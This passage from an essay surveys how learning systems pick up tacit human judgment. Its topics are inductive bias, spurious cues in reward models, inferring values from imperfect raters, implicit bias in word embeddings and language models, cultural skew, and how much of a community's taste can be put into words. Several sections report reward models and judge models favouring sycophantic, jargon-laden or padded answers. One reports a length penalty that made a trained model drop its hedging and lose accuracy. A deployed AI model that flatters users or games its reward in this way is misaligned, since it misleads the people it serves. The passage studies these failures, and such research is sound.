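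Wittgenstein also stressed training and how people naturally respond to it. A teacher guides the child's hand and underlines the digits that recur, and the child may or may not eventually continue alone. Ginsborg argues that the ability to continue comes before any grasp of a rule. A child can extend a pattern of dots and sense that one continuation fits what came before, and he learns what "add two" means partly through activities like this. Critics reply that a sense of fit doesn't single out one rule either, since the responses that feel fitting are consistent with several rules.

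That is a reasonable objection to Ginsborg's account as a theory of meaning. But shared human reactions do seem to explain why real pupils hardly ever write 1004. That explanation also supports the Dreyfus brothers' point that examples alone will not make a network generalise as people do.

### Inductive bias

A learning method is more likely to learn some of the rules that fit its examples than others. This built-in tendency is its inductive bias, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that every learning method must have one. The two small networks that gave different answers about the rival's resentful remark had different biases because they started with different weights. A large network's bias also depends on the network's design and on how the training program adjusts its weights.

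Researchers have found that neural networks tend to favour simple functions. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) describes experiments in which networks with random weights showed this bias before any training, on functions of yes-or-no inputs. Patterns in real data also tend to be simple, so the bias may partly explain why networks generalise well. It would also make a network unlikely to learn quus. The philosopher David Lewis made a similar point about people, remarking that quadding is "worse by a disjunction" than adding.

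But what counts as simple depends on how one describes things. *Solomonoff induction* makes this point about prediction in general, since any predictor favours what is simple by some measure. For a system that takes in words, "mentions money" may be a very simple feature, while the remark's effect on the widow has to be inferred from many clues. A mourner looking at the widow may see the hurt at once and hardly notice which words caused it. The system and the mourner could both prefer simple rules and still learn different ones. Developers usually build reward models from language models already trained on a great deal of text about hurt feelings, which probably narrows the gap but doesn't guarantee that the system and the mourner will agree on what is simple.

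In arithmetic, networks sometimes behave rather like Wittgenstein's pupil. Barman and colleagues tested models on addition. The models were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The researchers tried six remedies from earlier work. Many extended the range, some by a lot, but none removed the collapse. Barman and colleagues argue that a system that had learned the rule would get worse gradually, as a tired person does. But part of the failure might be in carrying out the rule rather than learning it, since other researchers have found that performance on long numbers depends heavily on how a network represents the position of each digit. That representation is part of the network's design, so the result at least shows how much depends on inductive bias.

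Barman and colleagues propose testing whether models can form general rules, for example by asking a model to turn a school word problem into a formula and then apply the formula to a variant with a new story and new numbers. They used 214 such pairs. This is more informative than checking answers alone, but by their own argument it cannot prove that a model has the rule, because 214 pairs are still a finite set of examples. Testers have to consider which wrong rules a network is likely to learn and look for cases where those rules would give wrong answers.

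### A thousand remarks

Suppose mourners have rated 1,000 remarks, half tactless and half harmless, and mentioning money coincides with tactlessness 95% of the time.

| | Tactless | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions money | 475 | 25 |
| Doesn't mention money | 25 | 475 |

One system learns only to condemn mentions of money. Another learns to judge how a remark is likely to affect the widow, and it disagrees with the mourners about one remark in 20, whatever the topic. Both systems agree with the mourners on 95% of new remarks from the same source.

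Researchers then collect another 1,000 remarks, 500 tactless and 500 harmless, with money mentioned in half of each group. The first system is right only about the 250 tactless remarks that mention money and the 250 harmless ones that don't, so its score falls to 50%. The second system still scores 95%.

The whole difference comes from the harmless remarks about money and the tactless remarks about other things, all of which the first system gets wrong. The original collection also contains such remarks, but a random sample of 200 would include only about ten. Checking those ten separately would reveal the problem, but they hardly affect the overall score.

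Training may stop at the cue because the cue alone removes most of the penalty. A system that gives each verdict a probability of one half has a penalty of about 0.69 per remark. If it relies on money and gives the expected verdict a probability of 0.95, its average penalty falls to about 0.20, a reduction of about 70%. Only 50 remarks in the thousand then push the training program to change the rule, and a large network might memorise those 50. If the mourners sometimes rate carelessly, the exceptions will also look just like rating errors.

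Breaking the link between hurtful remarks and money tests only whether a system is relying on money. The hurtful remarks might also be shorter or come later in the day, and the system could be relying on either of those differences.

### What reward models pick up

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports an experiment very similar to this example. The researchers took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other, and added a sycophantic opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If they chose which preferred and rejected answers to change independently, then in pairs where only one answer had the phrase, that answer was the preferred one about 94% of the time (0.64 out of 0.68). The paper's reward model, which is designed to separate what makes an answer good from what merely accompanies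 it, was much less sensitive to such cues than standard reward models.

Reward models also pick up cues that nobody planted. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model write pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. In one pair testing jargon, one answer said that exercise "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" and the other referred to "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges.

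On average, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The models preferred lists in 89.5% of cases, but people mostly liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the majority only about 15% of the time. A strong preference for a feature therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has gone wrong.

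The researchers looked for the source in the reward models' training data. Where one answer used a list and the other didn't, people had picked the list 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was only 54.4%, yet the trained models' preference for jargon was far stronger than people's. A slight preference in the examples seems able to become a strong one in the model. When the models were trained on extra pairs in which the padded or flattering answer was the worse one, their average disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

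Tests for reward models can also contain surface features that predict the right answers, and *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches for them. When the researchers ran it on RewardBench 2, a collection of human preferences, length and formatting predicted many of the verdicts in one part. In the part about safety, apologetic refusals always predicted the verdict. In the part about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features helped predict it. A high score can therefore mean different things in different parts of the same test. Another test, RM-Bench, includes hard cases in which a model can't rely on style, and *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models do little better than chance on them. The money system did no better than those models once money stopped being informative.

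If developers know about a cue, they can penalise it, but the training may then favour another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model and subtracted points in proportion to each answer's length. As they raised the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training caused neither change.

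This is probably because hedging adds words. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of how models express doubt, reward models also tend to score hedged statements below plain ones. A model pushed to be brief is therefore likely to drop "I think" or "probably".

Length is also connected with sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had described a quarrel online and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. The answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training experiment, a length penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy, although this difference suggests it might encourage flattery.

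Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score on a fixed set of answers can show that such a correction has worked, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The same scores could come from a correction that removes the bias, shifts it to another feature, or removes some real quality along with the bias. These outcomes differ only in the answers the model writes after further training, much as the pupil's answers differ from his teacher's only after 1000. Testers can distinguish them by examining those new answers for several cues at once. None of the 30 published works the researchers surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out the bad outcomes.

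Another approach is to reward a connection between the answer and the request. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, trained a second network to reconstruct the intent of a request from the answer alone. A condolence letter that could go to any widow would contain little information about the request. The network picked the shorter and less sycophantic answers with 87.7% accuracy, and using it in training made the reward model more robust when researchers padded answers or let them drift off topic. This is good evidence that the reward model relies less on a few known cues, but a letter can be full of details about the right widow and still be tactless.

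### Telling standards from mistakes

So far, the human verdicts have served as the correct answers, but raters make mistakes, and a written standard sometimes exposes them. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, for example, explicitly discourages sycophancy. In work that *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes, the language model Gemma chose between answers under the guidance of this constitution, yet a reward model fitted to Gemma's choices gave sycophancy a positive weight. The weight was near zero for choices by another model, Qwen, and negative for those by a third, GPT-OSS. Because the reward model scored answers against a rubric that named sycophancy, the researchers could see the unwanted weight and correct it.

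Mourners have no constitution to check their ratings against. Suppose an aunt rates the friend's joke as tactless. She may care more than the others about solemnity, or she may not have noticed the widow laughing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what she values, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour π:

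*p*(*R*) = π

A person's behaviour depends on both her values and her planner, the process that turns those values into actions and includes all her good sense and all her errors. Even someone who knew exactly what she would do in every situation couldn't work out her values from that alone, because any set of values would produce the same behaviour when combined with some planner.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same facts by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and found that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help here. One very simple explanation is that the aunt values nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that she values behaving in exactly this way and always succeeds. Both require little more than a description of her behaviour. A third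 replaces *p* and *R* in the sensible explanation with −*p* and −*R*. In this case, she wants the widow to be hurt, but is so bad at pursuing her aims that she keeps being kind. This explanation is about as simple as the sensible one because it adds only two minus signs.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the first two because it must specify how strongly each bias affects her. In one experiment, for instance, thinking about an irrelevant number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal and less secure. The shortest program that produces the aunt's behaviour might do so by modelling her actual values and lapses, in which case the sensible explanation could be about as simple as any other. Even then, simplicity would not rule out the explanation that she is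 kind by mistake.

A system that only has to predict the aunt's ratings can ignore all this and learn her mistakes along with her standards. Separating the two matters if developers want the system to judge better than its raters, or if the cause of a mistake is absent from the new cases. For example, if she misjudged the joke because she was sitting at the back, she might judge a similar one differently when sitting in the front row.

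People regularly distinguish standards from mistakes, and they often agree about which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions do not come from observation. Such assumptions may be modest. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) began by assuming that a person plans the same way in similar situations. This still allows the reversed explanation, so they added a second assumption, either that she is close to achieving what she wants or that we already know what she wants in some cases. We might know, for example, that the aunt wanted to comfort the widow when she brought her soup.

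These assumptions remove the obvious obstacle in principle, but the experiments had mixed results. Shah and colleagues simulated agents with known errors, such as shortsightedness and overconfidence, moving around a grid looking for rewards. Learning an agent's errors from its behaviour could work better than assuming the wrong ones. However, the neural network they used to represent the agent's planning was inexact, and this hurt performance more than learning the errors helped. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine learning from data with what people already know about human biases.

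Developers who combine several people's ratings assume that the raters share standards but make mistakes independently. If each of five mourners independently misjudges one remark in five, the majority will misjudge only about 6 in 100. But if all five are a little too impressed by long letters, the majority verdict will reflect that bias, and it will look like a shared standard.

But besides rating things, people apologise, say that they were tired, accuse one another of flattery and admit that they laughed at something they shouldn't have. If a learner can assume that people mostly mean what they say, these comments, many of them written down, are evidence about which verdicts were mistakes.

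## What unstated culture do models absorb from text and images?

A letter of condolence that says "you caused him so much happiness" sounds slightly wrong, though most readers would struggle to explain why. People who rate the word "cause" by itself call it neutral, but writers mostly use it with words like "damage", "illness" and "chaos", and it has taken on some of their negative connotation. Counting which words appear together reveals this pattern, which hardly anyone could state. This bears on Turner's doubts about how tacit understanding could pass from one person to another, because learners can all hear which words "cause" goes with even though they cannot see one another's dispositions.

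### Attitudes in patterns of word use

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) used such patterns to look for attitudes. They used word embeddings, an older and simpler technology than today's language models. A program processes a large body of text and gives each word a list of numbers, in this case 300, so that words with similar neighbours get similar lists. "Doctor" and "lawyer" get similar lists even if they never share a sentence, because both occur near "office". Researchers compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is close to 0 for unrelated words.

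Caliskan and her colleagues modelled their test on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure attitudes that people may not report. A person sorts words as fast as possible using two keys. Most people are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words, and insects with unpleasant ones, than when the pairing is reversed. The test for embeddings replaces speed with cosine. For each flower or insect *w*, it calculates

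*s*(*w*) = (average cosine of *w* with pleasant words) − (average cosine of *w* with unpleasant words)

and then the effect size

*d* = (average *s* for flowers − average *s* for insects) / (standard deviation of *s* over all the flowers and insects)

Suppose *s* is 0.30 for "rose", 0.10 for "lily", 0 for "moth" and −0.20 for "wasp". The flowers average 0.20 and the insects −0.10, a difference of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.18, so *d* is about 1.7.

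The real embedding came from 840 billion words of web text. It showed every human association that the researchers tested, including these:

| Association | *d* in people | *d* in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
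| Young people's names pleasant, old people's names unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns directly. The human figures depend on how much reaction times vary, and the embedding figures depend on how much associations vary from word to word. With two equal groups of words, *d* cannot exceed 2, so 1.81 means the male and female names hardly overlapped in their associations, not that the embedding was more than twice as prejudiced as the people. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) adds that such tests usually rely on short word lists and often include no neutral words for comparison. The test of names and careers used only eight names of each sex, so a different choice of names might have changed the result.

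Some of what the embedding had absorbed was true. The strength of its association between an occupation and women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States. Patterns of word use don't separate the fact that most nurses are women from the attitude that nursing is women's work, since both put "nurse" near "she". A child learning to talk also hears fact and attitude mixed together. Caliskan and her colleagues therefore suggested that anyone explaining how a prejudice spreads should first check whether learning the language would be enough to acquire it.

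Associations in text also change over time. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, trained a separate embedding on books from each decade of the twentieth century. To build a scale of affluence, they subtracted the numbers for "poor" from those for "rich", did the same with many similar pairs, and averaged the results. Every other word then has a position on the scale. They checked the method by asking 398 Americans to rate 59 things, such as steak, for class, gender and race. For an embedding trained on recent books, the correlation with these ratings was 0.76 for gender, 0.53 for class and only 0.27 for race. The figure for race may be low because the researchers had converted the books to lower case, which makes it harder to tell references to black people from references to the colour. An embedding trained on news articles reached 0.75 for race.

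Over the century, the words that marked people as high or low class kept changing, but wealth, status, taste and morality remained related in much the same way, except that education became closely tied to wealth. In a 2018 preprint of the study, Kozlowski and colleagues also found that femininity was associated with high class in the early decades, but this link had faded by the end of the century. Few of the books' writers probably meant to record these associations.

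The preprint also has an example of the embedding matching a historically misleading association that people hold. Black musicians in Detroit had a large part in creating techno, but both the embedding and the people surveyed placed it towards the white end of the scale.

### Associations that models disavow

Developers now train language models not to express prejudice, and the models usually reject a stereotype when asked about it directly. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues (2025) tested for stereotypes less directly. They gave models a shuffled list of words about careers and families and told them to write a name such as "Ben" or "Julia" after each one. The models tended to give the career words to Ben. Tests of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health showed consistent bias in 15. According to *Cross-Language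 Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025), the scores also helped predict the models' decisions. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that, in several languages, models showed no bias when asked directly but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

*Could you be wrong* (2025) describes ChatGPT pointing out the bias in word pairings it had just produced. The criticism is compatible with the pairings, because a model's choice between Ben and Julia may reflect knowledge of a stereotype. Similarly, some psychologists now think the Implicit Association Test reflects regularities in a person's surroundings more than private prejudice.

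Tact requires knowing common stereotypes. Someone who had never heard that old people are supposed to be forgetful would not see why a joke about lost keys might hurt an eighty-year-old. The association does harm when it also affects whom a model recommends for a job, but we can't tell whether it does only from which words the model pairs together.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) tested whether the associations persist when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. They used the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.5 means that the model assigned about three in four words to the stereotyped choice.

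| Model family | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Of the two large reductions, the one for Claude is clearer because the researchers tested a single model, Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning on and off. For GPT, they had to compare two different models. All of these systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

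Apsel and Jones then tried words that people rate as neutral but tend to use with bad things, like "cause", or good things, like "restore". The models made the same associations, and reasoning made no significant difference, so reasoning doesn't weaken learned associations in general. They suggest that it instead brings in values that developers have trained into the models, which cover race and gender but not the word "cause". They could not tell whether reasoning suppresses a biased answer or prevents one from forming.

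The result for "cause" is one of the few cases where a machine and a person may judge on the same basis. Apsel and Jones favour the view that people also acquire implicit associations by unconsciously tracking which things occur together. If so, the widow and the model could both judge "you caused him so much happiness" to be slightly off for much the same reason.

### Colours, sounds and tastes

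Text is a less obvious source for learning how things look, sound or taste. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gave three GPT models written descriptions of pairs of stimuli, such as the codes that web pages use for colours, and asked how similar each pair was. The best model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for both loudness and colour, 0.57 for spoken consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of musical instruments. For pitch and consonants, GPT-4's ratings agreed with people's about as well as two halves of the human raters agreed with each other. Its ratings also reflected the special similarity that Western listeners hear between notes an octave apart.

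Much of this could come from explicit knowledge. A colour code gives the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, and textbooks explain octaves and the colour wheel. When the researchers prompted GPT-4 to justify its pitch ratings, its answers included octaves and frequency ratios. Agreement was weakest for timbre, probably because an instrument's name gives little information about its sound. GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, but its lead over the other two models was no greater for colour than for pitch or taste.

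In another test, models rated how strongly people experience a word's meaning through each of the senses. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports that larger models' ratings were closer to people's, but that every model differed from people more than people differed from one another. The paper suggests that the models may be rating words in a different way than people do.

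Colour names are a more cultural test, because languages divide colours differently. Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). Marjieh and his colleagues asked people and models to name 330 colours from a list of 15 words. Russian speakers most often chose *siniy* for 29 of the colours and *goluboy* for 26. GPT-4, prompted in Russian, chose *siniy* for 18 and *goluboy* for 33. It had learned the distinction but put the boundary in a different place. In English, it called 46 colours turquoise, compared with 15 for people.

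People born blind also have to learn about colour without seeing it. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked blind and sighted adults to sort animals by features such as shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups largely agreed on everything except colour, the feature sighted people found easiest to put into words. If blind people had learned mainly by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. The researchers concluded that blind people work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

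Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) later studied reasoning about colour in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that a banana is yellow. But both groups thought that two bananas were more likely to be the same colour than two cars were, and they explained this in similar ways. They also made similar inferences about invented objects. Blind people had apparently learned general principles about colour from conversation more reliably than they had learned the colours of particular things.

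A language model is almost in the opposite position, because its training text pairs "yellow" with "banana" many times. Its answers about familiar objects are therefore weak evidence that it has learned the principles, and invented objects would be a better test. The blind participants' results also don't show that text alone is enough, since the participants could handle bananas and ask their friends questions.

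### Whose culture?

GPT-4 used the Russian colour words because the researchers prompted it in Russian. Prompts often don't specify a community, and the model's answers then tend to resemble those of some populations more than others. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked GPT questions from the World Values Survey and compared its answers with those of people in 65 countries. The greater a country's cultural distance from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70. In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) found that five OpenAI models gave answers like those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

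The simplest correction is to tell the model which country's people to answer for. In Tao and colleagues' study, this brought the newer models closer to the survey results for 71 to 81% of countries and territories. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) warned in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* that naming a country can also produce stereotypes of its people. They also found that translating a question into another language didn't necessarily make the answers more like those of that language's speakers.

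*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) questions whether such surveys measure a stable property of a model. Small changes in how a question was presented could change a model's apparent cultural leaning. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its agreement on others, and telling a model to adopt a culture's perspective had erratic effects. These results are a good reason to distrust claims about a model's exact position on a map of the world's cultures. They are weaker evidence against a general Western skew, which researchers have found with different surveys and several models.

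These surveys cover opinions that people can state, such as how important religion is to them. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to tact. It contains about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, and models judge whether a character's behaviour is socially acceptable. Given only the country and a general value, the models got fewer than 60% right, compared with over 90% for people. Even when given the relevant rule, the best models scored below 82%. The models did better on English-speaking cultures than on those of the global South, and recognised acceptable behaviour more easily than unacceptable.

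Current models would probably do much better than those older ones. But the stories came from a written guide to customs, so even a perfect score would mainly show that a model had learned the guide's contents.

Researchers could show image models figures that people from different cultures see differently, such as the Coffer pattern, and record whether the models report circles or rectangles, but the results would be hard to interpret because well-known figures appear online with explanations. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested models on pictures that resemble famous illusions but contain none, such as circles that look different in size and really are. Many models still treated them as illusions, apparently responding to the resemblance and giving the usual explanation. Similarly, a model could report hidden circles in the Coffer pattern because web pages describe them. Researchers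 would need new patterns built on the same principle, which they could show to villagers in Namibia and residents of London as well as to the model.

### Models as summaries of culture

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue against thinking of large models mainly as intelligent agents. Like writing, print and libraries, models let people use information that others have accumulated. They also reorganise it, as markets and bureaucracies do. A model condenses an enormous body of text into a form that people can query, much as a price condenses information about how people make and use a product into one number. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. On this view, a model that assigns the career words to Ben is passing on an association from the people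 who wrote its training text.

One of the four, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, applies the idea to unstated conventions. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), he observes that much of any tradition consists of formulas and templates, many of which even experienced practitioners never consciously put into words. People learn them by immersing themselves in examples and trying to produce their own. Shalizi thinks large models have learned nearly all of them. The models can respond to a new prompt because training has determined which different-looking contexts they treat as similar.

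This is very close to what Kuhn thought a student learns from solved problems. Shalizi nevertheless thinks models provide only what the historian Jacques Barzun called intellect, which is intelligence that a community has stored up as habits, signs and forms. Barzun distinguished this from intelligence itself, which belongs to individuals.

Like any summary, a language model leaves things out. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi compare models with the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators could mix good wheat with worse until the mixture barely qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how. Objecting to what a language model leaves out may be even harder, because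 nobody can say exactly which distinctions it has discarded.

Farrell and Shalizi expect models to do worse with small groups, with people who appear little in the training text and with anything new, because training for good average performance sacrifices accuracy in rare situations to gain it in common ones. The output may not show that it is less reliable in these cases. The essay cites a comparison in which an official who meets an odd case can use it to rethink what a policy means, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, perhaps with great confidence. For example, a model might give a family with unusual mourning customs advice suited to a more typical funeral, in the same assured tone it uses for common cases.

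Even where models do well, their output can hide differences that matter. Farrell and Shalizi think models are very good at translating between the jargons of the American armed services, but some differences in wording reflect real differences in how the services work. Similarly, a model might smoothly translate between two communities' words for "respect" even though one community shows respect by visiting a widow and the other by leaving her alone.

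A reader commenting on Farrell's newsletter post about the article complained that the article gives no clear reason for counting some technologies as cultural and others, such as steam engines, as neutral. Shalizi has a reasonable answer, that a cultural technology changes how people pass things on to one another. The reader also complained, fairly, that the article offers analogies instead of evidence, although the studies of word associations provide some of that evidence.

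A more serious difficulty is that learning from others doesn't prevent anyone from judging. The mourners also learned tact from what other people said and did. Farrell and his colleagues reply that people can perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs and form new goals, and that large models lack these abilities, though a future artificial system could have them. But this difference concerns how people and models deal with the world over time. It doesn't show that a model must judge a remark worse than a mourner when both read the same full description of it.

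The comparison with a summary also fits some kinds of training better than others. Unlike a library catalogue, a model that practises on problems with automatic checks can find solutions that nobody has written down, much as AlphaZero found its own way of playing chess. Tact has no automatic check, so the account of Farrell and his colleagues is more convincing for tact than for mathematics.

Finally, a model can handle a rare case by using what it has learned from similar, more common ones. Its training text may include very little about bookmakers' wakes but a great deal about funerals, gambling and affectionate insults, and these may be enough. This fails when a small group reverses the usual pattern. If silence means agreement in most of the training text, a model will tend to misread people for whom it means displeasure. More examples from those people could correct the error, but a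 group that passes on its customs mainly in speech leaves few to learn from.

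## How much of a community's taste can be learned, and how much can be put into words?

Some communities record huge numbers of verdicts but few of the reasons for them. Reddit readers vote for one short story over another, conference organisers reject most of the papers they receive, and editors move an article up a newspaper's homepage, usually without explaining why. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) used records like these to measure how much of a community's taste a model can learn to predict, and how much of that anyone can state as criteria.

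The researchers gathered 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts and set 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: mathematics, coding, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. Depending on the task, a model has to predict which changes to a piece of software its maintainers will accept, which papers other researchers will cite, which public comments a government agency will answer, or which jokes people will vote for, among other things. The researchers used only verdicts that people had already given for their own purposes, much as a young academic learns what her field values by noticing who wins the prizes. Most of the 317 million are votes, likes and follows that exist only as totals. About 16 million are separately recorded decisions, reviews and votes.

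### Programs, criteria and examples

Spangher and colleagues compared three predictors. The simplest uses only programs that run mechanical checks, such as whether code passes its tests or how a story divides into paragraphs.

The next adds written criteria. One criterion for a mathematical proof is that every inference is warranted, and one for a story is that small tensions keep the reader turning pages. A language model scores each text on one criterion at a time, and another model learns from past verdicts how much weight to give each score. To find criteria, the researchers mostly had language models compare successful texts with unsuccessful ones and propose what distinguished them. The models then looked at the cases the criteria got wrong and proposed more. The researchers also drew on a collection of 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guides and community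 rules.

The last predictor, the full model, is a fairly small language model that the researchers trained directly on the texts and verdicts, without specifying what to look for. They also trained a version that received the criterion scores along with the text, and counted whichever version did better.

The second predictor uses a long list of everything people managed to say about good stories, while the third learns from thousands of stories and how readers voted on them. If the third predicts new votes better, it has learned something from the examples that the list leaves out. Spangher and colleagues call the difference in performance the articulability gap.

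They measure success by a figure called the AUC. Suppose someone picks one popular and one unpopular story at random. The AUC is the chance that a predictor gives the popular story the higher score, so guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect predictor earns 1. For stories on the Reddit forum WritingPrompts, programs alone reached 0.609, programs and written criteria together reached 0.665, and the full model reached 0.792. Guessing already earns 0.5, so the researchers subtract it before working out how much of the predictable preference the criteria account for:

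stated share = (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%

The same calculation gives very different results for other tasks.

| Task | Programs | With written criteria | Full model | Stated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: readers' votes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Papers: citations | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Papers: acceptance at a conference | – | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
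| Code: maintainers accept a change | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Maths answers: votes | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Jokes: votes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| News: most-read articles | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
| Public comments: agency responds | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Stories: an annual best-of list | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | all |

In coding, mathematics, law and journalism, the typical stated share was at least 85%, though some tasks fell well below that. In humour, fiction and peer review, it was between 61% and 85%. Even mathematics had a gap, because people judge answers on more than correctness. Programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answer a person on a maths forum would accept. Criteria such as brevity and a clear line of argument were better predictors, presumably because people accept the explanation they can follow.

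A task can have a high stated share and still be hard to predict. The criteria account for everything the full model learned about the best-of list, but neither predictor did much better than guessing. Peer review is the one field where Spangher and colleagues could compare the full model with people. They randomly split each paper's reviewers in half and used one half's average recommendation to predict the conference's decision, which gave an AUC of 0.881. The full model's AUC was much lower, at 0.777, but the reviewers had whole papers to read, while the model appears to have been given abstracts.

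### Why jokes were easier to explain than expected

The researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. Programs did badly at it, but written criteria captured about 85% of what the full model could predict about votes for jokes. The best criteria included whether a joke sets up an expectation and then overturns it, and whether people would want to share it.

The second of these comes close to restating the question. A judge who can tell which jokes people will want to share already has most of the sense of humour that the criterion is supposed to describe. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that language models probably have such knowledge from their earlier training, and that how much people can articulate therefore depends on the judge. The rubric for funerals had the same problem. So the stated share measures how much of a preference people can convey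 in words to a judge who already understands a great deal, and someone who had never heard a joke would get much less from the same list.

### Surface cues and posting times

Spangher and colleagues report the 57% figure for stories. It uses the full model's score of 0.792, before they subtracted the influence of surface cues. These cues were 70 features that might predict votes without making a story better, including blank lines, very short paragraphs and the number of quotation marks. As they removed the influence of more of these features from the full model's predictions, its score fell towards 0.73. With a score of 0.73, the stated share would be 0.165/0.23, or about 72%.

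Neither figure is clearly the right one. Longer stories may be better, so correcting for length may remove some real quality. The correction behind the 72% was not applied to the criteria's score, although the criteria may benefit from some of the same cues. It is also a question of taste whether very short paragraphs are a surface cue or part of what readers enjoy. The researchers accept that no statistic can settle this, and left the final decision about each feature to a language model.

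The correction matters even more on other tasks. Spangher and colleagues tried it on 13, and the full model stayed ahead of the written criteria in only three. For conference acceptance, the model's score fell from 0.777 to 0.654, slightly below that of the criteria. The researchers call the other ten results uninformative because the correction is so severe. That is a fair reason not to count them as failures, but it means there is a gap in those tasks only if we trust the uncorrected score.

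Posting time is a more serious problem for the stories. It alone predicts votes with an AUC of 0.829, which is better than the full model. The full model isn't given the posting time, but it may pick it up indirectly, since a story written in ten minutes may read differently from one that took all evening. The gap between the full model and the criteria was 0.097 after controlling for the other cues, and 0.037 after also controlling for posting time. A gentler test, which compared only stories posted at similar points in the order, reduced the gap by about 30%. Some of the gap therefore seems to reflect unstated taste, but a good part of it may reflect which stories were posted earlier.

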